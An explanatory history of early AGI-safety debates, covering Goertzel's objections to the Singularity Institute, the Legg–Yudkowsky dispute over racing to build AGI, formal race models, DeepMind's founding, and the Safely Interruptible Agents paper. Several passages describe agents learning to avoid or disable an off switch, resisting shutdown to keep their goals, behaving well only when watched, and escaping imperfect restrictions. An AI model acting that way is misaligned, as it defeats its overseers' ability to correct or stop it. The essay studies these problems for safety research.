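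The argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings. His better objection was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He had made this point to Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, when she gave a guest lecture to his students in 2010. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked Friendly and a roughly human-like design, raise it carefully, and integrate it into society.

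This answers the argument about random minds well, but good intentions don't guarantee the result. One reader pointed out that software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested, and that an AGI's restraint towards people would be very hard to test. Another doubted that a good upbringing would be enough, because what a mind can learn depends on what kind of mind it is. Tigers, for example, sometimes attack handlers who have looked after them for years.

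The next premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon come to care little for people. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. But those changes all took place among human beings, who share most of their emotions and depend on one another, so they are weak evidence about a machine that only approximates human values. A reader also thought Goertzel had misunderstood the danger, which lies more in the difficulty of putting good values into a machine at all than in their drifting. Goertzel accepted much of this elsewhere in the essay, describing human values as fuzzy, always shifting, and mostly known through experience rather than words.

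The argument also assumes that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very smart person, and he expected somewhat gradual progress to that point. He gave little evidence for this judgement, but he was right that the institute had not established the opposite.

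Finally, the institute's supporters believed that a hard takeoff from any AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel had no strong opinion about how likely this was. He thought it depended on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over the coming decades by experimenting with early systems.

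### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was feasible. He argued that a proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, and that scientists might later revise the laws of physics that real computers obey. The proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn everyday ideas of safety or friendliness into one. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel considered this excellent science fiction but completely impractical.

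He also had an objection about computing power. His own theoretical design, GOLEM, might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it would need far too much computation to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would be somewhat unpredictable.

These are serious doubts about the institute's solution, but they do not reduce the danger. If an AGI without a proof would probably kill everyone and no proof is possible, the sensible conclusion is not to build AGI. Goertzel avoided this conclusion by rejecting the premises and by arguing that humanity would not voluntarily stop developing technology anyway. One reader took a middle position, suggesting that a complete proof was probably out of reach but that researchers could still get much closer to one than they would by following the usual practice of publishing everything and taking no precautions.

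Goertzel proposed to learn about AGI ethics by experiment. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, game characters, household robots and assistants for scientists, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. They would use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then choose its next step, which might be to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of hand. In its own research programme, the institute similarly planned to place AGIs in a simulated world with other agents and assess how ethically they behaved. It admitted that such tests could not guarantee safety.

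An intelligent system may behave well in a test because it knows that people are watching, which is a problem for Goertzel's plan. The plan also assumes that the early systems will stay weak enough to study. Goertzel conceded that malicious people might use the early systems for harm, or hastily build a superhuman AGI that then did bad things of its own accord. He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea, but an AGI that does things its makers did not intend poses much the same danger whoever builds it.

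### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, debated these questions with Goertzel in writing between January and March 2012. They disagreed about whether a very intelligent system could have a ridiculous goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, allowed this, but he suspected that it missed something. He called the goal stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with this goal would have no reason to change it.

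Muehlhauser relied here on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs with almost any goals would try to preserve those goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel thought this argument assumed competition among separate AIs, but even a lone machine has a reason to resist a change that would lead to fewer Mickey Mouse images. His stronger reply was that real minds may not pursue explicit goals so strictly, because doing so takes a lot of computation, and may drift away from some goals as they interact with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he was right, a system that drifted away from one bad goal might not end up with a good one.

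Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about the AGI Nanny. Muehlhauser had written with Salamon that building one would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrote itself. Finding such a way was one of the main problems the nanny was supposed to give people time to solve. Goertzel replied that a system could be well above human intelligence without being designed to rewrite itself in this way.

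Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute's supporters claimed more than they could defend. Salamon had told his students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged this, she argued only that there was some risk and that people should be careful. Other supporters had done the same. Goertzel said that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but not because of another person's intuition.

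Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, largely accepted the complaint. He agreed that the Scary Idea, which the institute had held for years, was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

But the weaker claim matters more than Goertzel allowed, because caution can make sense even if an AGI is far from certain to kill everyone. Suppose an AGI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise ends all death from disease and old age. With seven billion people alive, the expected loss is 350 million lives. About 55 million people died each year at the time, so a delay of up to six years would be worthwhile if it removed the risk, even without counting future generations. At 1 percent, the limit falls to a little over a year. Both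 percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that someone else builds an AGI during the delay.

The claim about random minds matters little to the disagreement, since Goertzel mostly accepted it and nobody intended to build such a mind. The fragility of human values matters mainly because it makes well-meaning designers more likely to get a bad result. The dispute therefore depends on how suddenly a takeoff would happen and how well an AGI would turn out if its makers gave it sensible goals and taught it patiently. Goertzel's experiments could provide the knowledge that a theory needs if progress is gradual and early systems reveal their faults, but they would come too late if a system can become uncontrollable before anyone has seen the relevant faults.

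Since 2010 AI has improved through many generations of systems, and researchers have learned a lot about the systems' faults by experimenting on them. This supports Goertzel's method. It is weaker evidence against a hard takeoff, because Goertzel thought one would become likely only after an AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent person.

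## The 2008–2009 argument over whether safety must come before building

In September 2008, Yudkowsky explained in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* why he had stopped trying to write an AI, and Shane Legg disagreed with him in the comments. Legg was a machine learning researcher who had recently finished a doctorate on superintelligent machines. Unlike Goertzel, he took seriously the idea that an AGI might well kill everyone, but he still thought the Singularity Institute had the wrong plan. He and Yudkowsky argued over whether safety work had to come before building an AGI or could be done alongside it.

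### Why Legg thought waiting would fail

Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on having a solution before building was unlikely to be first.

Yudkowsky answered that Legg had treated one problem as two. "FAI problems are AGI problems", he wrote, in which the designer has ruled out large parts of the design space as unstable. Programmers cannot add doing the right thing as a module, because it describes what the whole AI does. Suppose a system looks for actions that earn a high score, and its makers later add a filter to block the harmful ones. As the system gets better at finding high-scoring actions, it also gets better at finding harmful ones that the filter misses. A designer who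 had planned for safety from the start might have given the system something else to look for.

Computer security offers some support for this. The security expert Greg Morrisett told MIRI in a 2013 interview that redesigning and rewriting a system almost always makes it more secure than "bolt-on approaches" do. But engineers redesign a system after they have seen how the old one works and fails, so his experience also supports Legg's demand for a concrete design.

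Legg replied that none of this changed his point about time. The institute was one small group among many, and it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He said that if it was not first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Yudkowsky thought small size was less of a handicap. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he claimed that a well-designed mind would need so little data and computation that a small pool of programmers could teach it at first. This now looks wrong, or at least irrelevant to the AI that people have built, which has needed enormous amounts of both.

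His main answer was that a researcher should stop thinking about rivals altogether. He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, which is equally high however much time the climber has. He thought people who worry about how much time they have end up underestimating the problem. This may be good advice for a researcher, but it's poor advice for a donor, who has to care whether the work will be finished in time to matter.

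A commenter who signed as Yvain suggested, as a compromise, that a careful group continue its safety research until the last moment when it could still win, and then build. Yvain argued that an AI written with incomplete knowledge of Friendliness is still more likely to be Friendly than one written by a competitor who has never considered the matter. Yvain added that Yudkowsky must have a very low opinion of his competitors if he planned to continue research until he was fully satisfied.

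Yudkowsky more or less agreed that he did. He thought that people above a certain level of ability would not press ahead regardless of the danger, and that he had been close to that level in 2002, shortly before he stopped. He expected reckless people to waste years on bad methods, and anyone good enough to succeed to notice the danger and slow down. He admitted that he was generalising from one case, and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. Another commenter pointed out that intelligent people may willingly take large risks with other people's lives, or work for institutions that push them to. That objection has held up much better than Yudkowsky's hope, since many people who openly acknowledge the danger have gone on to build more capable AI.

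### Whether partial safety is worth anything

Legg summed up his own position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought worrying about AGI safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, so he thought it might not be hard to do better than they would.

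Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. He said that even a plan with a known 1 percent chance of success would count as a Friendly AI design, and that people should use it if disaster were otherwise 99.9 percent certain. But he objected that people who planned to do their best at the end had no grounds for claiming even a 1 percent chance.

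Nesov compared safety to a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who has found 100 of them still has about a quadrillion possibilities left. Finding ten more at the last minute cuts this to about a trillion, which makes a lucky guess a thousand times more likely but still hopeless. He thought Friendliness was like this because human morality is so complicated. In his view, an AI that missed part of it would at best be a genie that misunderstood people's wishes, and it would eventually escape any restrictions that were even slightly imperfect.

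An imperfect restriction on an AI, unlike a nearly correct key to a lock, may be enough if a slow takeoff gives its makers time to correct its goals. Nesov's argument therefore depends on something like a hard takeoff, which he and Legg hardly discussed.

Yudkowsky's standard was also less absolute than some readers assumed. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant in the AI's design, and a mathematical proof that the AI would be Friendly when it started, assuming the chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would try to prove before it changed itself. He did not claim this would guarantee success, but he could not imagine surviving with anything less.

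Legg asked Nesov for a concrete case in which it would be wrong to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov conceded that he had nothing against safety work if it meant halting the launch and developing a Friendly AI from the leading team's design, because that would take the project out of the race. He objected to tinkering with a nearly finished AGI for a month and calling the result safer. This position is close to Legg's, except that Legg had not said the leading team must stop if it ran out of time.

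### "Funding safe AGI"

In August 2009 Legg turned his criticism into a proposal in a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He had the impression that the institute trusted only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

He wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and pick up new teams with new ideas. In the background, it would develop general ideas about AGI safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

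This answers both of Legg's objections to the institute. Several teams using different methods have a better chance of producing the first AGI than one small group, and the safety researchers would eventually have a real design to study. A common owner could also tell its teams to share results or merge, which independent companies would be reluctant to do.

But an organisation that drops teams for slow progress rewards speed. A team that spent a year checking its work might lose its funding to one that did not, and people from the dropped teams would take their knowledge elsewhere, perhaps to a less careful rival. The managers would also have to recognise serious progress early enough to act on it. And "as safe as possible" sets no minimum level of safety. Legg's plan left open whether to launch the best available design if it still had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

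The plan needed far more money than the Singularity Institute had. The institute had paid for only one and a half programmers at OpenCog. Legg soon chose to build AGI himself and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

In a talk to about fifty people in London on 31 October 2009, Legg explained why he felt pressed for time. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports his forecast. By the early 2020s, Legg expected desktop computers to perform a million billion operations a second, and researchers to have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. He thought many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, some with access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop machine, but that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

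As evidence, Legg described a program called MC-AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man without built-in strategies for them. He had also asked neuroscientists when they would understand the brain's reward system, and they typically said well before 2020.

Much of Legg's forecast came true. By the early 2020s several well-funded companies were trying to build AGI with large neural networks, and nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI. The networks owed less to brain research than Legg expected. He was right that the theory would be late, but that doesn't show that safety work on a nearly finished AGI would be enough.

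### The race argument in numbers

The race argument favours building only if a careful group has a realistic chance of being first and its AGI would be safer than a rival's. A simple formula shows how these conditions fit together:

P(good) = p·s + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the chance that the group builds the first AGI, s is the chance that the group's AGI is safe, and r is the chance that a rival's AGI is safe. The numbers below are illustrative.

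| Choice | p | s | r | P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Build in a rush | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Build carefully | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Make rivals safer without building | 0 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The careful project does better than the rushed one even though it is only a quarter as likely to win. If p is its chance of being first, its P(good) is 0.05 + 0.75p, which equals the rushed project's 0.06 when p is about 0.013, or 1 in 75. With these numbers, rushing is better only if the careful group's chance is lower than that, so Legg's point that a small, careful group will probably lose is not enough by itself to justify rushing.

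His plan for late safety work does better. If a fast project with a 20 percent chance of winning can raise its safety from 0.10 to above about 0.24, it becomes a better bet than the careful project. Nesov's argument about the key implies that it can't. If he and Yudkowsky are right, r and the fast project's s are both practically zero, and even a careful project with a 1 percent chance of being first is the best hope. The two sides mostly disagree about how much safety a team can get without a finished theory.

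The formula can also be written as r + p(s − r), so building helps only if the group's AGI would be safer than a rival's. Nearly every group will think its own would be safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap", in which players who expect their own AGI to be safer have an extra reason to race. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post wrote that it is not always wrong to cut back on precautions because a competitor is even more reckless, but that people go wrong when they apply this argument with a bias towards themselves.

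The table also assumes that rivals do not react. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that speed leaves less room for caution. If the rushed project makes its rivals hurry, and r falls from 0.05 to 0.03, then P(good) is 0.044 and the group would have done more good by staying out. If the careful project provokes the same reaction, P(good) is 0.0685, which is still better than staying out.

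Making rivals safer looks best in the table only because I assumed that a group outside the race can double the rivals' safety. To do that, the group would need results that apply to other people's designs, and rivals willing to use them. Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* that he had never held out much hope for approaching "a random AGI project".

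### A formal model of the race

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Stuart Armstrong applied the race argument to governments (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). They thought a lead of a few months could be decisive for a country too. Everyone would share the risk of an accident, but the winner would get most of the benefit. They expected the countries most optimistic or cavalier about the risk to be the most likely to lead. They also thought speed and safety would often conflict. For example, more computing power would let an AI think too fast for people to supervise it in detail.

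They promised a mathematical model and published it two years later with Nick Bostrom as a co-author. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

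A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

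The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all the teams have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions.

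Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

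Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking. More surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry about how close the runner-up is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. The leader therefore drops to 0.3, so that the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions.

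Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from about 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

The model mostly supports the objection that a careful group entering the field would be one more competitor. It is more favourable to Legg's parent organisation, if common ownership makes the teams care less about which of them wins. Five teams that know nothing about their capabilities have an 80 percent chance of disaster at e = 1 and µ = 1, but none if e falls to 0.2. To get this benefit, the organisation would have to own every serious competitor. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

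### What the model leaves out

The number of teams is fixed, so the model can't represent a group that stays out of the race and publishes safety research for the others to use. Safety only slows a team down and never improves through research. Every team also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, which removes the problem of overconfidence that Shulman and Armstrong had raised. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged other simplifications, including that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that the model doesn't show how the race unfolds over time.

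*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model is also equally bad for everyone. This assumption fits human extinction but not smaller accidents that mostly hurt outsiders, which a company has even less reason to prevent. The assumption that precautions slow a company down is more realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

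The result about information is probably the least reliable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, supports part of the reasoning, since people who fell behind made more unsafe choices. But secrecy also makes agreement hard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can hold back for safety, but hidden capabilities make that restraint harder to sustain.

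*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, but the firms may still race if the danger is low enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

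## DeepMind: a company founded to build AGI and make it safe

Legg had proposed in 2009 that a parent organisation fund several AGI teams and make the leading design safe, but within about a year he was helping to start a single team. At the time, he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre at University College London, where he gave talks on how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. The talks attracted Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy and video game developer who also wanted to build a general AI. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and public policy.

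Legg told TIME that he often brought up AGI and its risks with people to "see how they react", because many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted to know who was comfortable thinking beyond the technology of the day.

He had formed his views in about 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said he had expected computing power and the world's supply of data to grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so people would look harder for such algorithms. He thought that by the 2020s a machine could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028.

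That year Legg also told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said he did not know how likely a badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, and that the chance might be 5 percent or 50 percent.

He was building AGI anyway because he still thought safety work without a concrete design would be shaky. One reader objected that researchers can study a family of designs, and check that it is safe, without trying to build an AGI. This is possible in principle, but people learned most of what they now know about large neural networks by building them.

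### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

DeepMind found its first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute. At the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, scientists, investors and enthusiasts discussed AI beyond the human level. Thiel was a principal backer, according to a news story on the 2007 event reposted by Chess Daily News. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco and then went to a party at Thiel's house.

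Hassabis later told The Sunday Times that he had spent months planning how to use "literally one minute" with Thiel. He talked about chess instead of his company. His point, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), was that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel was intrigued enough to hear the pitch. McDowell (2026) quotes Hassabis's summary of the business plan, which did not mention safety: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else."

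Yudkowsky helped to make the connection, according to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025). By then he had believed for more than seven years that nobody should build an AGI before knowing how to make it safe. The institute had also awarded Legg its Canadian prize, worth $10,000, for his work on machine intelligence. So the institute's conference, donor and best-known researcher all helped a company try to build AGI, which Yudkowsky thought nobody was ready to do. The institute had spent far more on OpenCog, probably with much less effect.

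### Why the same people funded both

Thiel reportedly provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. When Google bought the company, his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, held more shares than the three founders did. He had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for years. According to The New Atlantis, he said on a panel at the 2009 Summit that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

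He had given a more financial reason two years earlier. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) reports his argument that investors' only real choice is to bet that the singularity succeeds wildly, rather than that humanity is doomed. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity is doomed. This is sensible advice about where to put money, but it ignores how likely success is. Under this rule, an AGI company looks equally attractive whether its AGI has a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of being safe.

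A gift to the institute might improve the odds of a good outcome, and a share in DeepMind would pay off if things went well. Backing both was therefore consistent as long as the company didn't reduce those odds by more than the charity increased them, though nobody could measure either effect.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came to DeepMind through his interest in AI safety. He had met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California, where they talked for four hours. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* says that he then gave the institute $5,000 and later more than $600,000. His investment fund missed DeepMind's first round but joined the next two, acquiring about 1 percent of the company. At the price Google paid for DeepMind, that stake was worth roughly $6 million.

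In *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* (Müür, 2021), Tallinn named DeepMind as the most prominent of his biggest successes as an investor. The interview's subtitle refers to the "overlaps between investing and trying to shape the future of the world". An early investor can talk to the founders and hear their plans, which is useful to someone who fears the technology, but a 1 percent shareholder doesn't have the power to stop those plans.

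Thiel owned a significant stake, but he stopped investing in late 2012. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says Thiel found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream by then. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so his book is a very good guide to Hassabis's view of events but may be kinder to him than a rival's account would be. By 2013 DeepMind needed far more money and computing power than sympathetic investors were offering.

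### One part-time safety researcher

Legg recalled in 2023 that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, some three years after it started. The researcher had already published on AGI safety but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping all his capability research would hurt his career. The company then had several dozen staff. If it had fifty and he spent half his time on safety, safety received 1 percent of the company's effort. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2001 that a careful project would need to devote at most a tenth as much effort to Friendliness as to everything else, and DeepMind was devoting far less than that.

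In the same interview Legg said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group". He had certainly worried about safety from the beginning, but "group" is an overstatement for one person working part-time. Business Insider could not establish when the group began, but reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega were joining it in late 2016, when DeepMind had several hundred employees.

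The rest of the company was making fast progress. In 2011 Legg had said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw images and carry its understanding from one to another. In 2013 a DeepMind program learned to play seven Atari games from pixels, though it had to learn each one separately. In March 2016 the company's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

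Legg said the imbalance arose because almost nobody wanted the safety jobs. He was probably right, since working on safety could still badly damage a young researcher's career. The founders' belief in safety research was therefore not enough to make it happen alongside building AI. A company can hire capability researchers as fast as its money allows, but safety work has to wait until the subject becomes respectable.

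### How to interrupt an agent that learns

One of the first technical results came in 2016 from Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had also worked on the model of the AI race. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* examines what such an agent learns if people sometimes have to stop it.

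Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which its owners prefer. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, a job outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

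Newspapers described the paper as Google's "big red button". Building a button is easy, however, and Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that would not learn to avoid it. Their first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that the agent would not see it as part of the task. Let π be the agent's usual policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π_INT be the policy that the operators impose, such as "stop moving". The agent then follows the mixture

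θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here *I* is 1 when the operators have pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that a press takes effect. (In the full version, *I* can also be a probability.) An agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns, despite the interruptions, approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Only some learning algorithms meet this standard. Suppose an agent can stay in one room and earn 0.9 at every step, or go back and forth between that room and a second one and earn 1 at every step. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Moving is then worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should move. Now suppose the operators press the button whenever the agent is in the second room, the button works at least half the time, and the agent earns nothing for a step when it works.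 Moving is now worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if we count only the first interruption. An agent that includes the interruptions in its estimate will therefore stay in the first room, where the operators don't press the button.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, come to different conclusions here. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

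| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) | The best one available |
| Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent actually takes |

In the table, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and γ is the discount, which is 0.5 in the example. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best next action, even if the operators have just forced it to do something else, so its estimate for moving remains 2. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimate falls below 1.8 and the agent learns to stay where it is. To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong changed Sarsa slightly so that, after an interruption, it updates its table using an action drawn from its usual policy instead of the forced one.

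Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper "groundbreaking" in *Interruptibility*. Armstrong was a research associate at MIRI, which presented the paper as progress on corrigibility (MIRI, 2016). An AI is corrigible if it helps its makers correct or replace it instead of resisting them. So researchers who disagreed about whether anyone should build AGI could still work on the same theory.

### The limits of the result

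The proof requires the button to fail sometimes. If every press took effect in some situation, the agent might never explore it enough to learn what to do there. The probability θ that a press works must therefore start below 1 and rise slowly. Orseau and Armstrong use, for example, θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, about one press in fourteen still does nothing. Designers can choose a schedule with fewer failures, but it slows exploration, and an operator would want the button to work every time in an emergency, such as when a robot is at the edge of a cliff.

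The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the agent visits again and again. DeepMind's Atari program used a form of Q-learning, but there were far too many possible screens to list in a table. It relied on a neural network instead, so the theorem did not strictly cover DeepMind's best-known agent. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the agent the correct reward, but Yudkowsky thought that specifying the correct reward was most of the problem.

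They then proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They offered it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It does show that great intelligence doesn't make resistance inevitable, but it doesn't show whether the agents people actually train will resist.

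An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to break the button, but it also has no reason to look after it, and it won't prepare for being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a robot that its owners stop every night at 2 a.m. The owners would like the robot to put down whatever it is carrying first, which might need a completely different solution.

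The safety group turned the problem into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal, and on one square it has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted, which ends its attempt. It can first press a button that turns the interruptions off. A safe agent doesn't press the button, even though it will then fail half the time. The paper lists policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, among those that need some modification to be safely interruptible. Developers now use such methods to train language models to reason and act as agents.

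Other researchers soon extended the theory to several agents that people can interrupt separately, in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). But ten years after the original paper, the practical problem is still open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. It recommends shutdown controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning, and says someone must also be able to reverse what the agent has already done.

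The safety research with the largest practical effect was probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Leike, Legg and colleagues at DeepMind wrote with researchers at OpenAI in 2017. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a neural network learned from their choices what to reward. This let people teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into helpful assistants, which made the models do more of what people wanted and made them much easier to sell.

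### The sale to Google

With so little safety research to rely on, the founders tried to make sure the right people would control an AGI if they built one. According to Mallaby, Hassabis hoped to bring the best researchers together in a single team, an idea he and others sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A single project would have no rivals to race against.

But a single dominant project needed an enormous amount of money. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis disliked fundraising and was not keen to join Google, but believed its promise of enough computing power. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation in which Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it. Google completed the purchase in January 2014 for around $600 million.

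As their two main conditions, the founders asked Google not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. A 2019 investigation in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, described a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created, so Google could not simply take the technology for itself.

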